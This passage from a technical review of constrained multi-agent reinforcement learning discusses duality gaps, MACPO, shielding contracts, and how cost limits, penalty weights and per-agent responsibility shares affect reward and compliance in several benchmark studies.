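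For teams, the gap can arise without any such uncertainty. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024; the proceedings version of *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) describes a policy by its occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and joint action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For one agent, the average of two policies' occupancies is always the occupancy of a third policy. This makes the search for V(d) a linear programme, which has no duality gap.

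When several agents choose their actions independently, the occupancy must also factorise into one part per agent. This adds quadratic equations, which an average of two valid occupancies will usually violate. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, though such algorithms exist for a single constrained agent and for an unconstrained team whose members all see the full state.

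The proof also shows that the gap is the return the team loses because its members randomise separately. At any fixed λ, some deterministic joint policy is among the best, and agents following it have no random choices to coordinate. The bound D is therefore the same whether or not the agents can share randomness. If they can, the team is equivalent to a single agent, and V(d) equals D. Chen and colleagues calculate a gap of 3/4 in an example with two safety constraints.

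The two robots that must carry a parcel together show the same effect. They deliver it only if both take the shortcut, and a trip counts as one violation if either robot takes the shortcut. Under a limit of 0.5 violations per trip, D is 0.5 parcels for every policy class below.

| How the robots may randomise | Best deliveries per trip, V(0.5) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| They act on one shared random draw | 0.5 | 0 |
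| Each makes its own random draw | about 0.086 | about 0.414 |
| Neither randomises | 0 | 0.5 |

The strong-duality theorem of Khan and Subramanian seems to need the shared draw in the first row, because their proof uses a minimax theorem that requires a convex policy set, one that contains every blend of any two of its policies. A team can blend "both take the shortcut" with "both take the long route" in two ways. If each robot averages its own probabilities, the robots make two separate coin tosses, which gives 0.25 deliveries and 0.75 violations. Return and cost blend in proportion only if the team draws one of the two plans for everybody, which gives 0.5 deliveries and 0.5 violations, halfway between the values for the original plans.

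Khan and Subramanian define each agent's policy as probabilities over its own actions, given its own history. If this definition rules out a shared random draw, the parcel example contradicts their theorem. If it allows one, the theorem and the result of Chen and colleagues are both correct but apply to different classes of policy. The second reading is more charitable and suggests a simple remedy, which is to have robots load the same list of random numbers before a shift so that they can act on a shared draw without exchanging messages.

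Without a shared draw, a Lagrangian method can't hold the parcel team at its best compliant policy. At every multiplier, the team scores higher than that policy by either always taking the shortcut, which breaks the rule, or never taking it, which delivers nothing. Training will tend to push the team to one of these extremes.

Chen and colleagues' analysis of the primal-dual algorithm suggests that such a gap is more likely to appear as a violation than as lost return. They bound how far the algorithm's average return can fall short of the best independent policy, and this bound shrinks towards zero with more updates. Their bound on violations contains an extra term, twice the duality gap, that more training doesn't remove. These are worst-case bounds, so a particular run may do better. Still, a Lagrangian team with a surprisingly good return may be exceeding the limit to get it.

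Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm that works on the constrained problem directly, without a multiplier. It avoids the duality gap but can still fall short because each agent's local estimate of an action's value may not match that action's value to the team. They construct one example in which the primal-dual algorithm produces only non-compliant policies while the direct algorithm converges to the optimum, and another in which the reverse happens.

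### Constrained steps, one agent at a time

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), Gu and colleagues' other algorithm, checks the limits before it accepts an update. It is a trust-region method, so it keeps each new policy close to the old one, because estimates from the old policy's episodes become unreliable when the two policies differ too much. It measures this difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how much the action probabilities have changed.

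In the idealised version, the agents take turns in random order. Each looks for the policy that most improves the team's estimated return, given the changes that earlier agents have made, while an upper bound on every agent's cost stays within its limit. The bound has the form

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν × (sum of all agents' KL changes).

Gu and colleagues prove that a team that starts within its limits stays within them at every update, and that its return never falls. No Lagrangian method in this section has a guarantee this strong. The proof assumes that a cost depends only on the state and one agent's own action, so the cost of a clash between two agents has to be assigned to the state that results.

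The idealised version needs very small steps to keep this guarantee. The factor ν equals 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage, which is the most that a single action can change the expected cost. With γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 times the largest advantage. If an agent is one unit below its limit and the largest advantage is also one, all the agents together may change their policies by a KL divergence of only about 0.000025. When two agents are exactly at their limits, the formula allows no agent to change its policy, even if a better compliant policy exists. Return then stays the same, which still satisfies the guarantee that it never falls.

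Updating one agent at a time can also trap a team at a poor plan, like the two machines under a shared power cap.

The practical version of MACPO relaxes all of this. It limits the average KL divergence instead of the maximum, replaces return and cost with linear approximations, and shrinks the proposed step until the sampled data show an improvement and no breach. If the proposed step breaks a limit, a recovery step lowers the cost and ignores the reward. This can sacrifice return, especially if noisy estimates trigger recovery when the team is complying. *SafeDiSTL* points out that, because of sampling error, the approximations and the finite search, practical updates don't guarantee compliance on every trajectory. The constraint also applies to a discounted total, and Li and Azizan stress that such a constraint gives no assurance for all time.

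In 2021, Gu and colleagues compared their two algorithms with three unconstrained learners on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant", a running "half-cheetah" and a pair of arms that must fit a peg into a hole. Different agents controlled different parts of each robot's body, and the researchers tried three ways of dividing the body for each running or walking robot. The robots had to avoid walls and other hazards, and the environment emitted a cost as the risk of hitting one grew. The researchers trained every learner with five random seeds.

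The two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, started from policies that broke the rule but quickly brought the cost to zero or close to it. The cost fell steadily under MACPO and less smoothly under MAPPO-Lagrangian early in training. The three unconstrained learners, MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, violated the constraints heavily.

The reward comparison depends on the baseline. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the difficult ant tasks it earned more than unconstrained MAPPO. Both constrained methods often beat IPPO, in which each agent learns by itself, but neither beat HAPPO on any task. HAPPO is the most informative of the three baselines because its agents also update one after another, which makes it the most similar to the constrained methods apart from the rule. The advantage over MAPPO probably comes from this sequential updating, which would hide any reward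 lost to the constraint.

Gu and colleagues describe the rewards of their methods as "comparable" to those of the unconstrained learners. That is a fair summary of the three baselines together, but the baseline closest in design always earned at least as much as their methods. How much more is hard to state because the results are training curves without a table of final returns. The curves also don't separate the unavoidable loss from the loss caused by MACPO's cautious steps. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than MACPO under the same rule, which suggests that the choice of method accounts for at least part of the loss. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, single-agent tests from 2019 had pointed the other way, with Lagrangian methods keeping to the rule well but earning poor rewards.

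### Shields

A shield checks each action before it reaches the environment, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. If the shield's model covers everything that can happen in the environment, the team follows the rule at every step, during training and afterwards, regardless of what its policy has learned. Because a shield enforces the rule without tolerance, a designer who would accept an average of one violation per episode loses whatever additional return that tolerance would have allowed.

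A single central shield becomes impractical for large teams because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) instead compute a separate shield for each agent, which cut the computation from hours to seconds in two case studies. Applying the shields during training also produced significantly better policies for the same amount of training. A shield can therefore reduce the learner's shortfall, perhaps because the agents spend less time in situations that a good policy would avoid. It can also hinder learning, because an agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes.

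Giving each agent a separate shield can reduce performance more than the rule itself does. Adalat and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots at a doorway that fits one, with 1 meaning "go" and 0 meaning "wait". If each robot's shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, neither robot may ever go. The shields then prevent robot A from going while B waits, even though the rule permits this and it may be the best joint action.

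Their solution is a contract in which each agent makes one promise. If B promises to wait, A's shield can permit A to go. The robots then have two joint actions available instead of one, and the unsafe pair remains impossible.

To build such contracts, the designer writes the team's rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the trains never deadlock". A program lists combinations of simple promises and discards those that don't together imply the team's rule. For each remaining combination, it begins with all possible states and repeatedly removes those in which no set of individual permissions can keep every promise. If the starting state remains, the program certifies the contract, and each agent receives its own list of permitted actions. During training, a selection algorithm tries certified contracts for blocks of five or ten episodes and favours those that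 have recently earned the highest team return. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the guarantee holds throughout.

Return can depend heavily on such promises, as Pressure Plate, one of the six test environments, shows. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back. Since a holder might step off its plate at any moment, an ordinary shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways and everything beyond them, so the runner can't reach the goal. Under the contract, the holders promise to stay until the runner has arrived, so the runner may cross. The rule is the same in both cases, so the failure under the ordinary shield isn't part of the unavoidable loss.

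Adalat and colleagues ran each setting with three seeds for a million steps. In three environments (a railway, a cooperative foraging task and a line of cars), each agent could have its own ordinary shield. Contracts increased reward in these environments and brought it closer to that of a shielded team controlled by a single network. In the other three (Pressure Plate, a warehouse and a routing task called Connector), ordinary separate shields could not enforce the rule as written. The paper reports the effect on return as learning curves, without final values, so these results support a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size as a percentage.

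All these shielded teams faced the same rule, so the rule can't explain the differences between them. Part of the explanation is how many actions each contract permits, but a contract also helps by settling in advance who gives way. A stricter contract can therefore produce a higher return than a looser one, and the selection algorithm chooses contracts by return, not by how many actions they allow. Comparison with the centrally controlled team is an imperfect measure of the remaining loss, because central control makes coordination easier as well as permitting more actions.

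Contracts recover the best safe return only if the candidates include one that permits the best policy and training finds it. The search considered up to 12,001 combinations per environment. It certified 22 for the line of cars and 390 for the foraging task, where some safe contracts produced low returns. A shield can also stop agents from colliding without teaching them to take turns. Ritz and colleagues describe several agents that deadlock because they need the same exit.

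The construction needs a finite model that includes every transition relevant to the rule. A designer can build one for a warehouse grid, but may not have one for a robot with many joints. Without such a model, the designer has to rely on penalties, multipliers or constrained steps and measure how well the trained team complies.

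## Setting the limit and the penalty for violations

Someone who imposes a rule can usually choose how strict to make it. A warehouse could ban collisions or tolerate one per hundred trips, and the better choice depends on how many more parcels it could handle under the looser rule. A designer who sets a cost limit chooses the strictness directly, while one who sets a fixed penalty learns the resulting strictness only after training. The curve of the best attainable return V(d) against the cost limit d relates the limit to the penalty.

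### The slope of the curve

The curve begins at the lowest cost that any joint policy can achieve, because no policy satisfies a smaller limit. As the limit d increases, the curve rises or stays level, and it becomes flat once d is large enough to admit a policy with the best unconstrained return. For the robot that delivers one parcel per trip by the permitted route and two by a forbidden shortcut, the curve is V(d) = 1 + d up to a limit of one violation per trip, and V(d) = 2 from there on.

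Where strong duality holds, the optimal multiplier λ* gives the slope of this curve. Strong duality means that V(d) equals the highest value of R(π) − λ*[C(π) − d] over all joint policies. Now consider a different limit d′ and any policy π that satisfies it. Since C(π) ≤ d′,

R(π) ≤ R(π) − λ*[C(π) − d′] = R(π) − λ*[C(π) − d] + λ*(d′ − d) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

This also holds for the best policy under d′, so V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d). On a graph, the line with slope λ* that meets the curve at d never runs below the curve. Where the curve is smooth, that line is its tangent. Raising the limit by one unit therefore gains at most λ*, and lowering it by one unit loses at least λ*. If λ* is 3 parcels per violation at a limit of 5, cutting the limit to 4 loses at least 3 parcels.

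At a corner of the curve, more than one multiplier satisfies the condition. The shortcut robot has a corner at d = 1, where any multiplier from 0 to 1 satisfies it. An engineer who found a multiplier of 0 there might conclude that the rule does not reduce deliveries, although any tightening of the limit loses one parcel per violation removed.

The multiplier can be more misleading in a team without strong duality. Suppose two robots randomise separately and must both take a shortcut to deliver a parcel. They can deliver at most (1 − √(1 − d))² parcels per trip, where d is the limit. At a limit of 0.5, the best multiplier is 1, but the slope of the curve is only about 0.41. The curve also gets steeper as the limit rises. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 gains 0.003 parcels per trip, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 gains 0.53. Someone who tried only low limits would see almost no benefit and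 might wrongly give up on higher ones.

### A sweep on a small grid

The direct way to estimate the curve is to train a team at several limits and compare the results. Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues did this in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using two agents on a four-by-four grid. Both agents had to reach the same target square by the shortest path, and the team incurred a cost of 1 each time both entered the same square on the way. The limits were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 overlaps per episode.

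The experiment tested three Lagrangian learners. One controlled both agents jointly, another trained each agent separately, and the third used shared value estimates in training but gave each agent its own policy. Each learner had 10 runs of 10,000 episodes. The table shows the median cost of reaching the target, where lower is better.

| Learner | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
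| Joint controller | 2.41 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Separate learners | 1.81 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| Shared value estimates, separate policies | 2.15 | 1.71 | 1.56 |

Every learner reached the target faster as the limit rose, and each gained more from the first increase than from the second. This fits a concave curve, which climbs steeply under tight limits and then levels off.

The agents' routes may explain this. From the bottom left corner, two five-step routes to the target don't meet, so the agents can avoid an overlap without extra steps. From the bottom right corner, the only shortest route takes two steps, and the best detour takes four. Both trained agents took the short route from there, so they overlapped. An episode starts in that corner one time in 16, so this added about 0.06 to the average number of overlaps. A limit on the average lets the team keep the overlaps that would take the most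 extra steps to avoid, and each further increase in the limit allows overlaps that save fewer steps.

The size of the effect is less certain. Diddigi and colleagues describe the figures as average numbers of steps, but the shortest routes from the 16 squares average 2.5 steps, which is more than any figure in the table. Their formula for the cost discounts later steps, which may explain the low values. They also did not train a team without the rule, so the total loss in performance is unknown.

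Imperfect learning mattered about as much as the limit. A joint controller can copy any pair of separate policies, so its best result must be at least as good as theirs, yet it was the slowest at every limit. At the tightest limit the slowest and fastest learners differed by 0.60. No learner gained more than 0.59 by moving from the tightest limit to the loosest. (The separate learners had a slight advantage at the tightest limit, because they exceeded it, with 0.127 overlaps.)

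### Penalties in a StarCraft battle

Shmueli and Shperberg tested penalties on harder tasks with their method, Cost-Aware MAMBA (CA-MAMBA). It learns a world model, which is a simulator built from real episodes, and trains the agents on short episodes that the model generates. The model predicts observations and rewards, as in the earlier method MAMBA, and also predicts each agent's cost. Each generated episode starts from a situation in a real episode and lasts 14 steps, and a value network estimates the reward and cost that would follow. Like MAPPO-Lagrangian, CA-MAMBA then subtracts each action's extra cost, times a weight, from its extra reward, but it first rescales both to the same spread.

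Because of the rescaling, a weight of 1 makes one standard deviation of cost count as much as one standard deviation of reward. If the reward figures have a standard deviation of 10 and the cost figures have one of 2, a weight of 1 makes each unit of cost count as much as 5 units of reward. These standard deviations change as the team learns, so this ratio changes even when the weight is fixed. Anyone who wants the slope of V(d) from such a weight has to convert it to reward per unit of cost first.

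In the standard version of CA-MAMBA, the weight is a learned multiplier that starts near zero and responds to the cost of each real episode. Shmueli and Shperberg use real costs because the model underestimated cost in 17 of the 18 runs they checked, by about a third on the StarCraft map discussed below. They considered tightening the limit inside the simulation instead, and derived a formula for the safety margin. But if the average error in the predicted next state is above 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives a margin larger than any error the model could make. Their data could not show that the error was smaller than that, so the margin was of no practical use.

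Real costs can't correct every error in the model. If the model predicts no cost for a harmful action, even a very large weight won't discourage that action, because the weight multiplies the predicted cost.

In the StarCraft test, Shmueli and Shperberg compared six ways of setting the weight on cost under a limit of zero, with three runs of 100,000 steps each. They used the map 8m, the eight-against-eight battle in which weighting cost equally with reward led to more wins. The cost counts casualties and, if any enemies remain at the end, surviving friendly units.

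| How training set the weight | Final weight | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned from simulated cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Learned from real cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID controller | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

As the penalty weight rose to 1, the team lost fewer soldiers and won at least as often, probably because the penalty and the task favour much the same behaviour on this map. A team that protects its soldiers keeps more firepower. The game's reward gives credit for damage, kills and victory, while the cost signals a loss at the moment a soldier dies. Both may have helped the agents learn to win sooner. The differences among the three middle rows are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.43 in cost), but the improvement over a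 weight of 0 is much larger.

At a weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid combat until time ran out. This did not satisfy the constraint, because a battle that ends with enemies alive incurs the full cost of eight units. The team trained at a weight of 1 had lower costs and won more battles, so avoiding combat was the worse policy at any weight. The failure therefore came from imperfect training. In repeat runs at a weight of 5, the value network's estimate of future cost averaged only 0.13 units, far below the cost of a timed-out battle even after discounting. The network had apparently not learned to predict this final cost, while the penalty for losing a soldier was immediate.

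The PID controller failed in the same way. It set the weight from the current excess cost, the running total of past excess and the latest change, using settings that Shmueli and Shperberg had chosen for robot tasks. On 8m, the current excess reached 8 as soon as the team lost a battle, and this term alone raised the weight to 8. The weight passed 8 within the first 600 steps, before the team had learned to fight.

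The team did not meet the limit of zero under any of the six rules, which also makes the learned weight useless as an estimate of the curve's slope. Under a zero limit, the weight could only rise, by 0.00004 for each unit of cost. Its final value of 0.54 therefore reflects only the total cost the team accumulated during training, about 13,500 units. On another map, with only two friendly units, the weight reached 0.025 after the same number of steps. Longer training would have produced a higher weight for the same rule.

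With the learned weight, the limit can affect how well the team learns. On 8m, raising the limit from 0 to 4 increased the average cost from 2.05 to 5.03 and reduced wins from 95% to 69%. The looser limit can't have lowered the best attainable result, but it slowed the growth of the weight, which rises only when an episode costs more than 4 units, and the outcome was close to that of a weight of 0. Shmueli and Shperberg tried both limits on six maps. The limit of 0 gave lower costs and more wins on four of them, and the limit of 4 did so on the other two, so the effect of the limit on training is hard to predict.

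### Penalties under a speed limit

The second test used a task in which pursuing reward tends to raise the cost. Two agents each control three joints of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. The robot earns reward by running and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a set speed. An episode has 1,000 steps, so a limit of d = 25 permits speeding in 2.5% of them, and d = 5 permits it in 0.5%. Each table entry is an average over three runs of a million steps each.

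| How training set the weight | Reward, d = 5 | Cost, d = 5 | Reward, d = 25 | Cost, d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 2683 | 473.7 | 2550 | 399.5 |
| Learned from simulated cost | 1971 | 29.1 | 1913 | 87.0 |
| Learned from real cost, starting near 0 | 1974 | 18.2 | 2527 | 16.6 |
| Learned from real cost, starting at 1 | 2266 | 4.0 | 2605 | 19.1 |
| PID controller | 2077 | 6.1 | 1555 | 25.3 |
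| Fixed at 1, first set | 1954 | 0.6 | 2282 | 2.7 |
| Fixed at 1, second set | 1985 | 2.4 | 1905 | 1.2 |

At a limit of d = 5, only the teams trained with the fixed weight of 1 stayed within the limit, and they received about as much reward as teams trained with the standard learned weight. At d = 25, both stayed within the limit, but the fixed weight made teams more cautious than necessary, so they received 10% less reward than teams with the learned weight in one set of runs and 25% less in the other.

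The gap between 10% and 25% is due to chance. A fixed weight does not depend on d, so the four sets of runs at a weight of 1 are repeats of the same training. They average a reward of about 2,030 and a cost of 1.7. Runs with the learned weight at d = 25 had about 500 more reward and about 15 more speeding steps per episode. If both learners did equally well under their conditions, the curve's slope in this range is roughly 33 units of reward per speeding step.

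It is harder to establish how much the speed limit reduces reward in total, because reward varied widely among the runs that ignored the cost. The two entries at a weight of 0 are repeats of the same training, and their six runs average a reward of about 2,617. The average with the learned weight at d = 25 was 2,527, so the limit seems to reduce reward by only 3%. But the standard deviations for the two entries at a weight of 0 were 1,402 and 1,623.

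The largest of three values is always between 0.58 and 1.15 standard deviations above their mean. So the best run in each set that ignored cost earned at least about 3,490, while the best run with the learned weight at d = 25 earned at most about 2,790. The speed limit therefore reduced the best run's reward by at least 20%.

The 3% figure is the loss in an average training run, including runs that learned poorly without the rule. The 20% figure is probably closer to the unavoidable loss, because it comes from comparing policies nearer to the best attainable. Neither figure is precise, but quoting only the 3% would greatly understate how much reward is available at higher speeds.

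The speed at which the weight adapts also changed the result. With a step size ten times larger, the learned weight met the limit of 5, at a cost of 4.6, and earned 25% less reward than before. At d = 25, where the team already complied, the larger step size cut the reward by 55%, to 1,149, and eliminated speeding altogether. That is less than the same learner earned under the stricter limit. The rule was the same before and after the change in step size, so most of this loss came from training. (The 25% is itself uncertain. Shmueli and Shperberg had run two of the three baseline runs twice, and the earlier pair would have given a drop of 10%.)

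Starting the learned weight at 1 earned the most reward of the rules that met both limits on average. A weight that starts high restrains speeding early on and can fall if the team turns out to be well within the limit. But one run in three broke each limit, and the result on 8m suggests that starting much higher is risky.

These tests cover one StarCraft map and one robot, with three runs per setting. On HalfCheetah, each run's figures average only about its last five episodes. The evidence that a weight of 1 suits strict limits also comes only from these two tasks. On a four-legged robot with limits of 0.2 and 1, neither learned weight nor the PID controller complied, and Shmueli and Shperberg report no fixed-weight runs on that robot.

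### Changing the penalty after training

Training a new team for every weight takes a lot of computation, and chance differences between the teams add noise to the curve. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) propose CG-CMARL, a method that lets the designer change the weight after training. It treats the team as a collection of pairs. A single network, shared by all pairs, estimates the future task reward and the future collisions that would follow each combination of two agents' actions. To act, the agents subtract λ times the collision estimate from the reward estimate and exchange messages to find a joint action with a high total across all pairs.

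Suppose one action has an estimated reward of 10 and 5 expected collisions, and another has a reward of 9 and 1 expected collision. The agents prefer the first if λ is below 0.25 and the second if it is above. Since λ is used only in this comparison, one trained network yields a series of policies as λ varies.

In the test task, Simple Spread, teams of 3, 4, 6 or 10 agents try to cover an equal number of landmarks on a plane without colliding. Colliding agents pass through each other, so a collision has no direct effect on the task. Coverage is the share of landmarks with an agent nearby at the end, and the collision figure is the average number of overlapping pairs of agents per step. All results are averages over two seeds.

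| λ | Collisions, 3 agents | Coverage, 3 agents | Collisions, 10 agents | Coverage, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0055 | 47.6% | 0.1223 | 27.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.0037 | 46.2% | 0.1074 | 27.6% |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 17.5% | 0.0534 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 8.3% | 0.0343 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 3.9% | 0.0198 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.0022 | 1.3% | 0.0157 | 0.5% |

With three agents, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 removed a third of the collisions with almost no loss of coverage. Raising it further to 1 removed few additional collisions and more than halved coverage. At 10 the small team collided slightly more than at 5, which may be chance or, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest, the result of erratic evasive movements. (Their discussion mentions coverage of 70–82% for three agents, but no value in their full results exceeds 47.6%.)

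They compared these curves with MAPPO-Lagrangian and with four learners whose rewards included collision penalties at fixed ratios. For teams of three and four agents, some setting of λ gave both higher coverage and fewer collisions than every competing policy. With six agents, however, one MAPPO policy had slightly fewer collisions than any point on the curve, though it covered less than 3% of the landmarks. With ten agents, no point on the curve beat the MAPPO-Lagrangian policy on both coverage and safety, and the same was true of one MAPPO policy.

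Much of CG-CMARL's advantage comes from learning the task better rather than from how it penalizes collisions. At λ = 0, where collisions carry no penalty, it covered 47.6% of the landmarks with three agents, while the best competing policy covered 24.2%. A fair test of adjustable penalties would train the same network at several fixed ratios and compare those policies with the curve.

The curve also understates what the trained network can do. If all three agents used λ = 0.2 in a random half of episodes and λ = 5 in the rest, they would average 0.0027 collisions per step and cover 25% of the landmarks. This beats the policies at λ = 1 and λ = 2 on both measures, although Amaya-Corredor and colleagues mark those two policies as among the best trade-offs. One cause may be the collision estimate, which assumes that after the next action the agents will behave as they would at λ = 0. It therefore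 exaggerates future collisions for a cautious team, and the agents give up more coverage than they need to.

The same results show why a limit needs adjusting when the team grows. At λ = 1, collisions rose about sixteenfold between teams of three and ten, from 0.0034 to 0.0534 per step. But the number of pairs also rose, from 3 to 45, so the collision rate for each pair hardly changed, from 0.0011 to 0.0012. (The agents in the larger team were also smaller, which makes collisions less likely.) If a designer kept a team limit of 0.05 for the larger team, the rule would become about fifteen times stricter for each pair, allowing it to overlap in only 0.1% of steps instead of 1.7%.

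## Dividing a shared rule among agents

A limit on a team's total cost does not specify which agents should change their behaviour to meet it. Suppose two delivery robots approach a corridor that fits only one of them. Either robot can prevent a collision by waiting, but if one is carrying an urgent package, the team loses more when that robot waits. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Who Bears the Burden?* to show that two teams can obey the same rule equally well but differ in how much they achieve.

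A designer could split the limit equally among the agents, but they may then achieve much less than the rule allows. For example, the two machines that share a power cap of 10 units pack 15 parcels if each gets 5 units, but 20 if machine A, the more efficient one, gets all 10.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out that agents that adjust their own penalties independently may together break the team's limit. For example, if the two machines are below the cap, both may increase their power use at once and exceed it.

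The usual Lagrangian method uses one multiplier for the shared cost and subtracts the same penalty from every agent's reward. This controls the total cost but doesn't determine which agents should change their behavior to reduce it.

### How equal penalties make every agent wait

Suppose the robot with the urgent package gains 5 by entering the corridor, and the other robot gains 1. Each loses 12 if they collide. Early in training, each robot enters at random half the time. Entering earns the urgent robot 5 − 6 = −1 on average and the other robot 1 − 6 = −5, while waiting earns 0, so both robots learn to wait. Once the other robot has stopped entering, the urgent robot could enter safely and gain 5, but it won't learn this if it has also stopped entering.

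If the same total penalty of 24 is instead split into 4 for the urgent robot and 20 for the other, the urgent robot gains at least 1 by entering, even if it collides, so it learns to enter. The other robot would then lose 19 by entering, so it learns to wait. The ban on collisions is unchanged, but the urgent package gets through.

In this example, each robot learns from its own reward. If the robots shared a single reward, both would benefit when the urgent package arrived, so they would have no conflict over who should wait. They could still fail to learn who should wait, because an equal penalty for a collision doesn't indicate which robot should have acted differently.

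### Learning each agent's share

Cao and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), is for agents with separate rewards. It keeps one learned multiplier λ per constraint. Each agent i also has a responsibility share ρᵢ. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. With N agents and one constraint, agent i trains on

effective reward = own reward − N × λ × ρᵢ × shared cost.

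With equal shares of 1/N, every agent is penalized λ per unit of cost, as in the usual method. In the corridor example, N is 2 and λ is 12. The shares are 1/2 each in the first case, and 1/6 and 5/6 in the second. The shares affect only training. Cao and colleagues judge the result by welfare, a weighted sum of the agents' original returns, and weight all agents equally in their tests.

Changing the agents' shares of the rule can provably change welfare while the team's cost stays exactly at its limit. Each set of shares selects one generalised Nash equilibrium. When the shares change gradually, so does the equilibrium, and λ adjusts to keep the cost at its limit. The proof covers only active constraints, meaning those that keep the agents from earning more.

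The proof needs several conditions:

- Each agent's return is concave in its own policy parameters.
- Each shared cost is convex in the parameters of all agents together, and some joint policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit.
- The agents' incentives are strongly monotone. Roughly, each agent's incentives depend more on its own behaviour than on the behaviour of the others, which rules out a second equilibrium for the same shares.
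- The same constraints stay active as the shares change, and no active constraint duplicates another.

Neural network policies violate these conditions, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The corridor violates them too, because under equal penalties the urgent robot enters in one equilibrium and waits in another.

A simple game from their appendix does satisfy the conditions. In one two-machine version, each machine wants 10 units of power and loses half the square of the amount it gives up. The limit allows 10 units in total, so together they must give up 10. In equilibrium, each machine's fraction of this reduction equals its share. With equal shares, both give up 5 units and lose 12.5, for a total loss of 25. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, they give up 8 and 2 units and lose 32 and 2, for a total of 34. The shares therefore affect welfare even though total power use is 10 units in both cases,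 but equal shares give the smallest total loss.

Equal shares give the highest total reward in a class of such games. Under equal shares, each agent reduces cost until the next unit of reduction would lower its reward by λ. Because this marginal loss is the same for every agent, shifting the burden from one to another can't raise the total. This result holds if the theorem's conditions are met, the designer weights all agents equally and no agent's behaviour affects another agent's reward.

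When agents affect each other's rewards, unequal shares can help. In another example from Cao and colleagues, two agents use two limited resources. Agent 1's use of the first resource harms agent 2, while agent 2's use of it benefits agent 1. For the second resource, the effects are reversed. The best division gives agent 1 three quarters of the penalty on the first resource and one quarter on the second. Compared with equal shares, this reduces the total loss from 0.5 to 0.375 while keeping the use of both resources at the limit.

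In realistic tasks, nobody can calculate the equilibrium for each set of shares, so LiRA estimates the effect of the shares during training. It copies the current learners, trains the copies for a few updates and measures their welfare to estimate how a small change in the shares would affect it. The estimate includes the penalty's direct effect on each update and its indirect effect through the data that the changed policies collect next. LiRA then adjusts the shares, discards the copies and continues training the original learners. Training the copies requires extra simulation. In the building task described below, LiRA collected 24 short batches of data for the copies for every 10 it used to train the original learners.

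### LiRA in four tasks

Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four simulated tasks. In CityLearn, the task is to keep the occupants of three buildings comfortable, with a limit on how far the buildings' combined electricity demand can exceed a grid cap. In MABIM, 400 agents each manage the stock of one product, with limits on the cost of rejected orders at two links between warehouses and stores. In Harvest, seven agents collect a common resource, and in MetaDrive, four vehicles share a limit on safety events.

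The comparison methods were equal shares and a separate learned multiplier for each agent. The results below are averages over three seeds, or six for MetaDrive. Higher welfare is better, including when it is negative.

| Task | Measure | Limit | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn | Welfare (thousands) | | −16.87 | −16.87 | −14.51 |
| | Demand above grid cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 | 28.44 | 28.73 |
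| MABIM | Welfare (millions) | | −596.31 | −597.27 | −591.36 |
| | Rejection cost, first link (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 | 21.56 | 21.30 |
| | Rejection cost, second link (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 | 27.54 | 28.68 |
| Harvest | Welfare | | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 |
| | Shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 | 33.38 | 36.82 |
| MetaDrive | Welfare | | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 |
| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 | 1.337 | 0.890 |

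LiRA had the highest average welfare in every task. No test included a team without the constraint, so the tests compared ways of dividing the rule but did not measure how much the rule itself reduces performance.

In CityLearn, welfare improved by 14% at almost the same cost. The separate multipliers stayed equal, and so made no difference, because they started equal and responded to the same total cost. Although this result looks most like the situation in the theorem, the details suggest a different explanation. In one pair of matched runs, equal shares left Building 1 too cold in 314 of 719 steps and Building 2 too cold in 232, while Building 3 was often too warm. LiRA gave the two cold buildings shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and both then cooled less. Total reward rose by 4.88 thousand, of which 4.43 thousand came from Building 1.

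Building 1 had a reason to cool less under any shares, because this saved electricity and raised its comfort reward. A well-trained policy would already have cooled less, unless the building was cooling in advance for later hours. The larger penalty seems to have corrected a training error, so LiRA probably reduced the learner's shortfall rather than selecting a better equilibrium. Each building's comfort also depends mainly on its own cooling, and equal shares would have been best in such a game if it met the theorem's conditions.

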